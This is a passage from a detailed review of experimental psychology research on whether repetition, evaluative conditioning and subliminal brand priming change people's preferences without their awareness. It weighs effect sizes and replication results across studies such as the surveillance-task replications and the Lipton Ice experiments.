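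Liking for visible outlines rose slightly with more exposures (d = 0.17), but the effect for hidden outlines was far from significant (d = 0.02). When the researchers compared the two conditions directly, in the 544 students with complete results for both, they found no reliable difference, so the experiment doesn't show that exposure works only when people are aware of it. The estimate for hidden outlines, based on 597 students, had a margin of error of about 0.16 either way, so the hidden effect could have been as large as the visible one. De Zilva and colleagues accept that this experiment alone supports no strong conclusion about awareness.

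They suspected that the outlines looked too much alike, and repeated the experiment with photographs of faces and 240 other students. The effects of visible exposure were now much larger:

| Experiment | Liking, visible images (d) | Liking, hidden images (d) | Did the liking effects reliably differ? | Students who saw a "hidden" image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 0.17 | 0.02 | No | 36% |
| Faces | 0.86 | 0.06 | Yes | 64% |

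Here the direct comparison did find a difference. The effect (d) was 0.67 for visible faces and 0.09 for hidden ones among the 65 students with complete results for both. This is the study's best evidence that awareness matters. It is much weaker evidence that hidden exposure does nothing, because with so few people the margin of error on the hidden figure is about 0.5, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

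The last column may matter most for interpreting the older research. More than a third of the students in one experiment, and almost two-thirds in the other, saw at least one image that was supposed to be invisible. According to de Zilva and colleagues, the recognition test that earlier researchers usually gave at the end would not by itself have given them a reason to exclude these students. If the same thing happened in earlier studies, people who had seen some of the images may have produced effects that researchers called unconscious.

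The students also gave slightly higher ratings to images that broke through more often, which de Zilva and colleagues take as support for this explanation. But the correlations were very weak, at 0.04 for outlines and 0.14 for faces. They could also have another explanation, since a striking face may be both harder to suppress and more pleasant to look at.

Defenders of subliminal exposure can reply that flash suppression hides too much. Researchers disagree about how much of a suppressed image the brain processes. Some studies find responses in areas that deal with emotion and complex objects, while others suggest that little survives beyond basic visual features. If a mask lets more through, an octagon flashed for a millisecond might still become easier to process, while a suppressed face would not. De Zilva and colleagues concede that their results might then apply only to flash suppression.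 This wouldn't explain why Newell and Shanks, and Fox and Burns, also failed to find the effect with brief exposures, but those studies were too small to settle the question either.

Recent work has not settled the question. In *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) showed 204 people a new stimulus subliminally either 30 times or not at all. Only the 30-exposure group accurately predicted their scores on an implicit test, and the researchers concluded that people can become aware of attitudes that hidden exposure created. This would be an odd kind of hidden influence, since people would know the attitude but not its cause. But the conclusion relies on finding accurate prediction in one group and not in the other, and de Zilva and colleagues' first experiment shows why such a contrast should be interpreted cautiously.

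There is now little evidence that exposure increases liking more when people do not notice it. Hidden exposure may sometimes make people like a simple image slightly more, but this is unproven. A large preregistered experiment that used masks, adjusted them for each person and checked awareness on every trial would be more informative than further argument about the 1989 averages. Even a clear positive result would show only a small preference for one meaningless shape over another, among people who were staring at the place where it appeared.

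### Exposure that people can see

Stafford and Grimes tested visible exposure in a more natural setting. They put unfamiliar company logos in the top right corner of the slides during the first three lectures of an introductory psychology course. Each logo appeared nine times, for about two minutes in total. The lecturers never mentioned the logos and no student asked about them. Three days after the last exposure, 230 students chose between an old and a new logo in each of ten pairs. They preferred the old one about 60% of the time and recognised it 57% of the time.

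The 60% matches Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's figure for hidden octagons, but here recognition was associated with stronger preference. Stafford and Grimes estimated a coefficient of 0.46 for recognition, which multiplies the odds of preferring a logo by about 1.6. For a student otherwise equally likely to choose either logo, recognising one would raise the chance of choosing it to about 61%. This goes against the idea that people discount a feeling of ease once they know where it comes from.

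Whether recognition or liking comes first is less certain, since liking a logo may also lead people to say they recognise it. Students who were sure they had seen a logo that was in fact new preferred it about 63% of the time. Stafford and Grimes take this as a sign that a feeling of familiarity is enough to increase liking, but the students may instead have felt familiar with logos because they found them attractive. The basic result also has a weakness. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc swapped their two sets of octagons between participants, but all of these students saw the same ten logos, so some of the preference could come from the logos themselves. The researchers had picked logos that people rated about equally, and they adjusted for the small differences that remained.

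The lecture experiment is closer to everyday exposure than flashes in a viewing tunnel. The students could see the logos, and many later recognised them. The researchers asked which logos the students preferred and which they remembered, but not whether the lectures had affected their choices, so they did not test influence awareness.

Visible exposure doesn't always increase liking either. Jason Chow and colleagues at Vanderbilt University hoped to use it to help people settle into care homes, by showing new residents photographs of staff and neighbours. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) reports that they first ran four experiments, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 neutral faces varying numbers of times and identified each person's gender, to make sure they looked. Five to ten minutes later, they rated how much they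 thought they would like each of 48 people. Repetition made no difference in either age group, and the researchers found substantial evidence against an effect in every experiment.

Both age groups preferred the younger faces, so the ratings were sensitive enough to detect some preferences. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike a stranger from a photograph. But the students in de Zilva and colleagues' second experiment also rated faces and showed a large effect, so reluctance can't be the whole explanation. Chow and colleagues also mention the decline effect, the tendency of some findings to shrink as evidence accumulates.

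*Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* (2024) reports another inconsistent result. People who had just meditated rated neutral faces they had seen before a little over 0.3 points higher than new ones. People in the control group rated old and new faces almost identically, at 4.27 and 4.30. The study had only 72 people in three groups, so it is poor evidence that meditation matters, but it shows how easily two small studies of the same effect could reach opposite conclusions.

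Van Dessel and colleagues ran three much larger experiments, with 3,623 visitors to a research website in total. In the first two, people saw the invented words "FEVKANI" and "LOKANTA" (which Zajonc had used in 1968) for one second at a time. One word appeared more often than the other, ranging from zero versus two exposures to one versus twelve. In the third, people saw three made-up food brands zero, two or twelve times.

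When people rated their liking on a nine-point scale, the more frequent word gained 0.13 points and the more frequent brand 0.09. These gains correspond to d values of 0.07 and 0.05, using a version of d for comparisons within the same people. De Zilva and colleagues calculated d in a way that gives values about twice as high, so their 0.17 for visible outlines would be about 0.08 using the same version. The two results are therefore very similar and very small.

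Effects on the Implicit Association Test were somewhat larger, at 0.15 and 0.18. At 0.15, roughly 56 people in 100 would favour the more frequent word, compared with 50 if exposure had no effect. The effect was only 0.06 on another implicit test, in which people judge whether a Chinese character looks pleasant just after seeing a brand. There was no effect on a third, which is based on how quickly people classify good and bad words after seeing one of the invented words.

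These results count against the idea that people merely mistake ease for liking when asked for a rating, because in the second experiment everyone took the implicit test before giving a rating and the association test still showed an effect. Van Dessel and colleagues favour the inference account, partly because the effect was robust only among people who correctly remembered which item they had seen more often. But their evidence that memory matters is mixed. In a combined analysis of the two implicit tests that had shown effects, the standardised preference was 0.11 for people who remembered correctly, 0.08 for those who thought both items had appeared equally often and 0.01 for those who thought the less frequent item had appeared more often. The difference between 0.11 and 0.08 is negligible, and their Bayes factor favoured no difference. People who do not remember which item they saw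 more often may therefore still be affected a little.

What people do with an item also seems to affect how much they like it. Kirby had students hold four letters in mind and look out for them among four others. Although both sets appeared equally often, the students later liked the rehearsed letters better, with a d of 0.34 when they chose between letters and 0.84 on an implicit test. The rehearsed letters were also the ones that mattered for the task, however, so some of the preference may come from their usefulness.

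*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with repetition and then falls, in the shape of an upside-down U. As an illustration, suppose that after n exposures liking has changed by 0.06n − 0.0015n² points, where the first term is the gain from each exposure and the second is a penalty that grows with the square of the number of exposures. Liking would be up by 0.45 points after ten exposures, peak at 0.6 after 20 and return to its starting level after 40. Research reviews often place the actual turning point somewhere around 10 to 20 exposures.

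Zajonc's logarithmic curve flattens but never turns down. He tested no more than 25 exposures and may have stopped too early to see a decline. Montoya and colleagues found the upside-down U for visual stimuli but not for sounds, and they conclude that existing theories do not adequately explain their findings. Fluency alone should not make something less pleasant as it becomes more familiar, so a theory needs to add at least something like boredom.

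In Van Dessel and colleagues' experiments, seeing an item twice rather than never mattered more than any later repetition. Brands seen twelve times were hardly more popular than brands seen twice. This suggests that a new product or an unknown politician has more to gain from exposure than a familiar one. *Headlines win elections* (2023) reports preregistered experiments in which seeing candidates' names in fictitious news media changed people's voting preferences, whether the coverage was positive or neutral. Voters who know little else about the candidates may reasonably take a name in the news as a sign that someone is a serious contender. If so, the result is better evidence that people draw inferences from exposure than that they automatically like what is familiar.

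Visible exposure can therefore increase liking, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for hidden exposure. But the average gain in the largest tests is tiny, some careful experiments with faces find no effect, and too much repetition can undo the gain. These experiments give little reason to think that repetition alone would change an established political view, let alone a value.

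## Can pairing a thing with something pleasant change attitudes unnoticed?

Repetition alone does little, but advertisers usually also show the product next to something people already like. Heycke (2018), in *Contingency Awareness in Evaluative Conditioning*, imagines someone in a new country choosing between unfamiliar brands of bottled water at the same price. She may favour one because she saw it on a poster with cute puppies, and avoid another because she saw it in a dirty bin. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning, a change in how much people like something because it appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant.

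Researchers have argued about the role of awareness since the earliest studies. In 1957 Staats and Staats showed people nonsense syllables while an experimenter read out words for them to repeat. Each syllable appeared with 16 different words, either all pleasant or all unpleasant. People later rated the syllables paired with pleasant words higher. The difference remained after Staats and Staats excluded everyone who reported noticing the pattern, and they concluded that people may learn this way without awareness.

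Hardly anyone now disputes that pairing a thing with something pleasant can change attitudes toward it. Heycke reports that Hofmann and colleagues pooled 253 studies in 2010 and found an average effect of d = 0.52, several times what the largest experiments found for repetition. But that average doesn't measure the effect on people who fail to notice the pairing. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, count explicit memory of the pairings among the strongest influences on the size of the effect.

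### Automatic links or noticed relations

On an associative account, seeing the water and the puppies together creates a link in memory, so seeing the bottle later brings back some of the good feeling. The link forms automatically, so it should form even if the traveller never notices the pairing. Most psychologists who believe in such links hold a dual-process theory, in which people also reason about what they have seen.

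On a propositional account, pairing changes attitudes only through reasoning. The traveller must notice some relation between the two things, such as "this brand goes with puppies", and treat it as a reason to like the brand. It may be a poor reason, and she may reach it instantly, but she has to notice the pairing first. This account easily explains why the relation matters. Showing sunscreen next to a picture of sunburn needn't make people dislike the sunscreen, because they understand that it prevents the burn. Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, cite experiments in which people came to like something less when they learned that it was opposed to the pleasant thing beside it. A dual-process theorist can reply that reasoning overrode the link in those cases.

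Another possible explanation is misattribution, which resembles the fluency explanation of mere exposure. The puppies briefly please the traveller, and she mistakes that pleasure for a reaction to the water. She is more likely to make this mistake if she doesn't know where the feeling came from, so noticing the pairing might even weaken the effect.

Evidence that unnoticed pairings change liking would therefore be a serious problem for the propositional account. But the dispute is only about contingency awareness. Even on the propositional account, the traveller could notice the puppies without realising that they had influenced her.

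The accounts also bear on how long the effect should last. If liking rests on a belief that the brand goes with puppies, seeing the brand many times without puppies should weaken that liking. Sweldens, Corneille and Yzerbyt (2014), in *The Role of Awareness in Attitude Formation Through Evaluative Conditioning*, list several studies in which it often did not. Hofmann and colleagues' pooled results showed a smaller effect after such exposure, and Heycke considers the matter unsettled.

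### Two Pokémon among hundreds of pictures

The best-known evidence for conditioning without awareness comes from the surveillance task, which Olson and Fazio introduced in 2001. Participants play a security guard watching a screen. The experimenter shows them a target, a Pokémon character, and asks them to press a key whenever it appears.

In a recent version, pictures and words appear one or two at a time for 1.5 seconds each, with no gaps. Each of the five blocks has a new target and 86 screens. Ten screens show the target, 38 show irrelevant pictures or words, 30 are blank, and eight show the pairings being tested. In each pairing, one of two other Pokémon appears about a centimetre from a word or photograph. One of the two always appears with something pleasant, such as the word "terrific", and the other with something unpleasant, such as "upsetting". A blank screen comes before and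 after each pairing. Over nearly 11 minutes, participants see each of these two Pokémon 20 times, with a different word or photograph each time.

Participants have to glance at the pairs to check that the target isn't there, but they have no reason to think about them. This makes the task a good test of incidental exposure, though not of subliminal exposure, because the pairs are visible.

Participants then fill in two questionnaires, which create a delay. Next, for each of 30 pairs of images, they choose the one they prefer as quickly as they can. Ten of these choices involve one or both of the critical Pokémon. The experimenter then asks whether they noticed anything out of the ordinary, or anything systematic about which words and images appeared together. Olson and Fazio treated people as aware only if they correctly described both pairings. Among the rest, they found a preference for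 the Pokémon paired with pleasant things (g = 0.27, where g is d corrected for small samples).

Their article has more than 800 citations, but few researchers had published results from the task itself. In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues found 23 studies in ten papers, with an average effect size (g) of 0.20. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. When Moran and colleagues corrected for this bias, the average fell to 0.07, and the margin of error just included zero.

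They then repeated the experiment in 12 laboratories with 1,478 people. The original researchers approved the design and suggested changes they thought would make the effect easier to find, such as using less familiar Pokémon. One also collected data. Before starting, the team fixed four rules for deciding who had been aware. For each rule, the table shows the share of people who counted as aware and the effect after excluding them. *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022) later reported the shares.

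| Who counted as aware | Share of people | Effect in everyone else (g, with 95% interval) | Effect in the aware (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who described both pairings correctly in answer to open questions (Olson and Fazio's rule) | 7.6% | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.30 |
| Those who mentioned any regular pairing in answer to the same questions | 30.6% | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | 0.33 |
| Those who said yes when asked whether one creature had always come with positive things and another with negative things | 47.9% | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) | 0.24 |
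| Those who said yes to that question and could also say which creature was which | 26.9% | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.37 |

The effect was small (g = 0.12) but statistically significant under Olson and Fazio's own rule. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about 55 people in 100 would lean toward the Pokémon paired with pleasant items, compared with 50 if the pairings had no effect. The effect was even smaller under the other three rules, and not significant.

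An effect this small also casts doubt on the earlier studies. If the true g is 0.12, the typical published study had about a 14% chance of finding a significant result, but 48% of the published studies reported one.

### Why the researchers read the same data differently

Olson and Fazio called the result "an unqualified replication". Under their rule, the effect went in the predicted direction in 11 of the 12 samples, which would happen by chance about three times in 1,000. Under each of the other rules, it did so in 9 to 11 samples. The four estimates in the table did not differ significantly from one another, so the data don't establish that the effect depends on the choice of rule.

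They also argued that the stricter rules can wrongly exclude participants who are unaware of the pairings, since these participants may guess the right answer from which Pokémon they like.

That objection is reasonable where participants had to pick out a creature, but weaker where they answered open questions, because few people would invent a pairing that nobody had mentioned to them. Excluding everyone who mentioned a pairing in answer to those questions also left an effect of only 0.05.

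Some of Moran's co-authors thought Olson and Fazio's rule was too lenient. It counted people as unaware if they described one of the pairings but not the other, reversed the two, or said that certain things kept appearing together without saying whether they were pleasant. Kurdi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the replication, reanalysed the data with these people as a separate group.

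They also explained why comparing the four estimates had settled nothing. The 1,007 people who mentioned no pairing at all were also among the 1,340 whom Olson and Fazio's rule counted as unaware. Researchers who compare the two estimates are mostly comparing people with themselves. In the reanalysis, each person belonged to only one group:

| Group | People | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Described both pairings correctly | 110 | 0.31 |
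| Partly aware | 333 | 0.36 |
| Mentioned no pairing | 1,007 | 0.05 |

The partly aware people made up a quarter of the supposedly unaware group but accounted for about 70% of its effect. With them included, the group's average effect is (333 × 0.36 + 1,007 × 0.05) / 1,340, or about 0.13, which is close to the 0.12 that Moran and colleagues reported.

Kurdi and colleagues argue that these people had noticed enough to produce an ordinary conscious effect. This is convincing for someone who noticed that one Pokémon kept appearing with nice words, but less so for someone who got the pairings the wrong way round, since her conscious belief should have made her prefer the other Pokémon.

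In a stricter analysis, they removed everyone who counted as aware under any of the four rules. The effect in the remaining 665 people was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.1. This counts against an effect as large as the older average of 0.20, but not against a very small one. A Bayes factor with standard settings favoured no effect by about 23 to 1. When they assumed that any real effect would be small, it fell to 1.6 to 1, which is close to no evidence.

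The awareness questions also certainly misclassified some people. Some passed an awareness test that few others passed but failed one that many passed. The share of people who mentioned any pairing ranged from 15% in one laboratory to 74% in another, although all the laboratories ran the same program. But people who noticed the pairings and then forgot them would have counted as unaware, and any effect in them should have raised the unaware group's average effect, which was still only 0.05.

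The effect was weak even among people who noticed. The average across all three groups was about 0.14, roughly a quarter of Hofmann and colleagues' figure. Pairings seem to change attitudes much less when people are busy with another task than when they are free to watch, although the two figures come from different procedures and may not be strictly comparable.

### Stopping people from noticing

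Questions at the end of an experiment test what participants remember, so other researchers have tried to keep them from noticing the pairing at all.

Dedonder, Corneille and colleagues, in *Overcoming Correlational Pitfalls*, did this by showing some pictures at the edge of people's vision. Fifty-eight students looked at the centre of a screen while a happy or angry cartoon face appeared with a photograph of an unfamiliar product. The pair stayed on screen for 60 milliseconds before a mask covered it. Some products appeared close to the centre and others far to the side, where people see little detail. Each pairing appeared ten times.

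Students later rated the products from 1 to 8. Products shown near the centre averaged 5.24 if they had appeared with the happy face and 4.66 if they had appeared with the angry one. Products shown at the edge averaged 5.04 with the happy face and 5.31 with the angry one, a small difference in the opposite direction that was not reliable. Every student saw products in both positions, so differences in mood or effort between groups can't explain the result.

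The study was small, however, and the students remembered the pairings poorly for products in both positions. On average, they matched 2.29 of the four central products and 1.91 of the four at the edge with the right face, when guessing would give 2. An implicit test showed no conditioning for products in either position. The students may also have been unable to make out the products at the edge. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about products that people could see but did not connect with the faces.

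Another approach is to keep people's minds busy. In earlier experiments that Dedonder and colleagues describe, conditioning was weaker in participants who had to keep track of a series of numbers than in those who listened to neutral music. This suggests that conditioning needs attention, but Dedonder and colleagues accept that the difference could also arise because people who have been working with numbers think less about what they like.

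Researchers have also hidden one of the two things completely. Kurdi and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 that used flash suppression, the technique de Zilva and colleagues used with faces, to keep one out of awareness, and there was no conditioning effect. *Does association formation contribute to evaluative conditioning?* (Bading, 2021) includes experiments with Christoph Stahl in which conditioning occurred only when people perceived a masked nonsense word.

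Heycke designed his experiments to favor subliminal conditioning. In one, he made the hidden items relevant to participants' goals. In others, he presented the paired items at the same moment or had people choose between items, in case choices were more sensitive than ratings. Across the experiments, the evidence pointed to no effect when the items really were invisible. He suspects that people in some earlier studies had seen more than the researchers assumed. Dedonder and colleagues had similarly complained that most subliminal conditioning studies assumed the items were invisible without testing this with sensitive methods.

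They named one exception, a 2006 experiment by Rydell and colleagues. Participants read about a man who behaved well, while negative words flashed by too briefly to see. Others read about bad behavior and were shown positive words. When asked, people said they liked the man who behaved well, but their scores on the Implicit Association Test matched the hidden words. Participants seemed to hold two opposite attitudes to the same person.

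This became one of the main pieces of evidence for dual-process theories. Heycke and three colleagues ran two registered replications, one in Cologne and one in Columbia, Missouri. The implicit measures did not reflect the hidden words in either replication.

As in the research on hidden repetition, the displays may have hidden the items too well for any link to form. The experiments are good evidence that pairings people can't see don't change how much they like something, but weaker evidence about pairings people could have noticed and didn't.

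### When a good memory looks like no memory

To tell whether people noticed a visible pairing, researchers still have to rely on memory tests. Most commonly, they show people each item again and ask whether it had appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. They count a right answer as awareness of that pairing and a wrong answer as unawareness. Ingendahl and colleagues argue that this method makes conditioning without awareness look weaker than it is.

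People differ in what they find pleasant, so a researcher can misjudge whether a participant noticed a pairing. A participant with a dog allergy, for example, might see a brand next to a puppy, remember the pairing, and come to dislike the brand because she dislikes the puppy. When the researcher asks what kind of picture came with the brand, she says "unpleasant". The researcher has classed puppies as pleasant, so he records that she was unaware of the pairing. Her dislike of the brand then counts as evidence against unaware conditioning, although it shows that conscious conditioning worked.

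A few such cases can hide a real effect. Suppose people see 200 pairings, remember 160 and miss 40. Suppose also that conditioning moves liking by half a point toward whatever the person felt about the picture, whether or not they remember the pairing, and that one picture in ten makes people feel the opposite of what the researcher intended.

Of the 160 remembered pairings, 16 involve a picture that struck people the opposite way from what the researcher expected, so people give the "wrong" answer and the researcher counts all 16 as unaware. People guess on the 40 missed pairings and get 20 wrong. Those 20 also count as unaware, and two of them involve a picture that struck people the opposite way. Across the 36 pairings counted as unaware, liking moved in the expected direction in 18 and in the opposite direction in the other 18. The average change is zero, even though unaware conditioning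 was as strong as conscious conditioning.

The bias grows with the number of pairings that people remember, because more of the remembered pairings are misclassified. Ingendahl and colleagues checked six earlier experiments to see how often participants disagreed with the researchers about the pictures. In the five that didn't require quick answers, they found outright reversals for 1.5% to 6.4% of pictures. At a reversal rate of 4%, the bias in the example above would still cut the measured effect by more than half.

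Their remedy was to ask each participant whether she found each picture pleasant, and to count her as aware if her memory matched her own feeling. They ran four preregistered experiments with 502 people, who saw invented brand names such as "SOLEDAN" beside photographs. For the first three, they chose mild photographs because people would often disagree about them. In the table, a negative number means that people gave lower ratings to names they had seen with pleasant pictures.

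| Experiment | Pictures that struck people the opposite way | "Unaware" effect, usual test | "Unaware" effect, corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each name with the same picture, five times | 31–32% | −0.53 | −0.12 |
| One showing compared with five | 30% | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| One picture compared with five different ones | 29% | −0.55 | −0.28 |
| More names, stronger pictures, one showing | 5% | −0.34 | −0.31 |

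The usual test gave a strongly reversed effect in every experiment, as it had in several earlier studies. No theory of conditioning predicts that people who miss a pairing will form the opposite attitude, so the reversal is good evidence that something is wrong with the test. The correction removed most of the reversal in the first two experiments, but no experiment found a positive effect without awareness. Among people classed as aware by the corrected test, the effect ranged from 0.36 to 0.51.

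The correction hardly helped in the last experiment, where few pictures drew the opposite reaction from the one intended. Ingendahl and colleagues attribute the remaining reversal to participants guessing from their own likes and dislikes. Suppose a participant dislikes the sound of "SOLEDAN" from the start, sees it once with a puppy, and forgets the pairing. When the researcher asks whether the picture was pleasant or unpleasant, she says "unpleasant" because she dislikes the name. The researcher classifies her as unaware of the pairing, and her dislike makes it look as if the puppy made her like the name less. Asking people about the pictures can't correct this, and Ingendahl and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using such tests to estimate unaware conditioning.

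Their argument seriously weakens studies that relied on these tests, though they admit that unaware conditioning could exist even if they haven't found it. The argument matters much less for the surveillance task, where each Pokémon appeared with 20 different words and pictures, so a participant's unintended reaction to one of them would hardly change the overall impression. It does not apply to experiments that prevented people from seeing the pairing, because researchers did not have to sort those participants by what they remembered.

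Ingendahl and colleagues also raise a doubt about the positive results. Someone who notices that a brand always appears with puppies may guess what the experimenter expects and rate the brand highly to be helpful. Some of what looks like conscious conditioning may therefore not be a change in liking.

### Newer tests

Some researchers have used more elaborate methods to separate memory from liking. In one, participants see an item and press "pleasant" or "unpleasant" to report which kind of picture they remember appearing with it. If they don't remember, half of them report how they feel about the item, and the other half report the opposite. Memory shifts both groups' answers in the same direction, whereas liking shifts them in opposite directions, so researchers can estimate each separately. Using this method, Hütter and colleagues reported in 2012 that some conditioning occurred without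 memory of the pairing. In 2020 Waroquier and colleagues reported conditioning even when people said they were guessing at random, but Ingendahl and colleagues note that another team could not replicate it.

That team gave people two pairs of buttons, one for reporting a memory and the other for reporting a feeling when they remembered nothing. The choice of buttons shows which pairings each person believes she remembers, and disagreements about the pictures should not bias the result. In two small experiments, when people thought they had forgotten a pairing, their feelings did not follow it. The first experiment was inconclusive about whether there was no effect, and the second gave clear evidence that there was none.

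The most recent test measured fear rather than liking. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, recorded the brain activity of 81 people who sat with their eyes closed. Each trial consisted of a spoken word, a vibration on one hand and then a sound. At first, animal words always came with a vibration on one hand and clothing words with a vibration on the other, and the sound was harmless. The experimenters then broke this rule on half of the trials, and a loud burst of noise followed each time. Nobody told participants to look for a pattern. In interviews afterwards, 50 could explain when the noise came and 31 could not.

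Pavlov and colleagues measured a slow brain signal that builds up when people expect something. In the aware group, it was larger before the loud noise than before the harmless sound (d = 0.56). In the unaware group, the difference was smaller and not significant (d = 0.30). They conclude that associative learning in humans requires awareness of the pairing.

The data don't support so general a conclusion. The preregistered comparison of the size of the difference in the two groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072). The clear difference between the groups was in another brain rhythm, which was only an exploratory measure. With 31 people, a real effect of 0.30 could easily miss significance. The aware group had also shown signs of paying closer attention before the first burst of noise, so attention may have produced both the awareness and the learning. The rule was unusually complicated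 too, since neither the word nor the vibration predicted the noise on its own. Nobody rated the words or vibrations, so the experiment can't show whether liking changed.

*Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* (2025) reports a contrary result. Eighteen participants were counted as unaware of which cue signalled the unpleasant event. Their ratings of how much they expected it still differed clearly between the threatening and the safe cue, though less than other participants' ratings did. They may have learned without awareness, but since they were consciously rating what they expected, they more probably knew something about the pairing that the awareness questions missed.

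## Do subliminal messages change what people choose?

The best-known claim about subliminal messages came from the market researcher James Vicary, who announced in 1957 that he had tested hidden advertisements at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, Vicary said he had flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Hungry? Eat Popcorn" for 1/3,000 of a second at a time during the film *Picnic*, and that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coke sales by 18.1%. The announcement caused a public scare and led to bans on the technique.

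Other researchers tried to reproduce the result and failed. Business Insider reports that a visitor to Fort Lee later found that the cinema's manager had never heard of Vicary, and that the cinema was too small for the numbers in his report. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* recounts that Vicary called his invention a "gimmick" in a 1962 interview with *Advertising Age*. Ornes (2008), in *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, adds that Vicary admitted he had collected too little data to be meaningful. His sales figures are therefore worthless as evidence, though it is unclear whether he ran a small test or none at all.

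### Iced tea for thirsty people

Almost 50 years later, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, tested a more modest version of the idea. While participants did a visual detection task, the name "Lipton Ice" flashed 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each time. A control group got "Npeic Tol", a meaningless string with almost the same letters. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and Spa Rood, a common mineral water, and rated how much they intended to drink both drinks and Coca-Cola. Finally, they answered two questions about their thirst.

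In the group exposed to the brand name, thirstier people were more likely to choose Lipton Ice and said they were more inclined to drink it. Thirst made no such difference in the control group. People who arrive thirsty may differ from others in other ways, so in a second experiment Karremans and colleagues made half of the participants thirsty with a salty sweet. The hidden name again influenced only thirsty people.

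The proposed explanation is that the flashes make Lipton Ice come to mind more easily, but that this affects a choice only if the drink meets a need the person already has. A thirsty woman looking for something to drink would think of Lipton Ice first. If she weren't thirsty, she would have no reason to act on the thought.

On this account, the flashes influence a choice without creating a preference, much like the poster by the till that reminds a customer about lemonade. The woman might rate iced tea and mineral water exactly as she did before. The effect should also be limited to options that a person already finds roughly acceptable, so someone who hates iced tea would presumably still take the water.

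Karremans and colleagues checked awareness by asking a separate group to report the hidden word, which is a less sensitive test than a forced choice. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues point out in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* (2009) that the 23-millisecond exposure was also fairly long. In other studies, some people could detect words shown for only 17 milliseconds.

Bermeitinger and colleagues therefore ran their own version with a stricter check. Sixty-four people, mostly students, played a computer game while one of two invented logos for dextrose pills flashed for 10 milliseconds about 120 times, including a practice round. A mask followed each flash. The word "Konzentration" also flashed, to make people want to concentrate. Between rounds, players could eat pills from two bowls, each marked with one of the logos. Half the players had been exposed to one logo and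 half to the other, so a general liking for one design could not explain the result.

Tired players, who presumably needed more help concentrating, ate more of the pills with the hidden logo than of the other pills. The correlation between tiredness and this difference was 0.34. Afterwards, each player tried 50 times to tell which logo had just flashed up, and on average they did no better than guessing. This is much better evidence that people were unaware than the check in the iced tea experiments. But the main analysis included only 61 people, and Bermeitinger and colleagues measured tiredness rather than manipulating it. As they acknowledge, tired people may simply be more susceptible to hidden images of any kind.

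### What happened in later tests

*Warning* (Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues, 2013) reports two further experiments in which hidden brand names again influenced people for whom the drink was relevant to a goal. Warning people about the hidden advertisements weakened the influence, even when the warning came after the flashes. A late warning can't have stopped anyone from processing the name, so it probably made people more suspicious of whatever came to mind. The British Psychological Society cautions that the link between the warning and the choice was obvious in this study, and that nobody knows how long such a warning would work in everyday life.

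In *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, Smarandescu and Shimp (2015) tested whether the effect would hold in more realistic conditions. In their first study, a hidden brand name increased thirsty people's intention to buy a less popular drink competing with the market leader. In the second, it influenced which brand thirsty people chose in a simulated shop. The third study was like the second, except that people waited 15 minutes before choosing, and the effect disappeared.

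We would expect this if the flashes only bring a brand to mind for a while, since a lasting preference should have survived the wait. However, the comparison is between separate studies, so chance may explain some of the difference. The delay is still a serious practical problem for advertisers, because most people who see an advertisement are not about to choose a drink within the next few minutes.

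The most recent test is *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, a poster Huestegge presented in 2024. The first experiment had 230 participants and varied how thirsty they were and whether the hidden item was a familiar drink brand or a comparable non-word. Some of the results suggested an effect, so the second experiment, with 146 people, used only the most promising condition and made everyone as thirsty as possible. It found no effect on choice.

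The second experiment is more informative because it retested a hint from the first. Studies with several conditions and measures often contain such hints, and the best way to find out whether they are real is to test them again. But the second experiment had only 146 participants. If half were exposed to the brand name and half to the non-word, the margin of error on the difference in their choices would be about 16 percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as Vicary claimed for popcorn, but it could easily have missed a shift of five points.

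The evidence for brand priming is mixed. Several studies found that it works in people with a matching need, but Karremans and Stroebe co-wrote both the original study and the 2013 one. Other teams changed the procedure, so their results support the general idea more than they confirm the original experiment.

### Does priming change behaviour at all?

Brand priming belongs to a much larger literature on behavioural priming, the claim that an incidental cue can change what people do by activating an associated idea. In one study, people who had been thinking about professors did better on a trivia test than those who had been thinking about football hooligans. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes another in which reminders of money made people work harder on difficult tasks and become less willing to help others. Most of these cues were visible, but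 people supposedly didn't notice their influence, so this literature is relevant to influence awareness as well as to subliminal messages.

In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) searched for every close replication, meaning a repeat that tried to follow the original methods as exactly as possible. They found 70, which tested 49 findings with a total of 30,372 people, compared with only 3,087 in the original studies. Only 12 of the 70 (17%) produced a significant effect in the original direction, and 94% found a smaller effect than the original study had.

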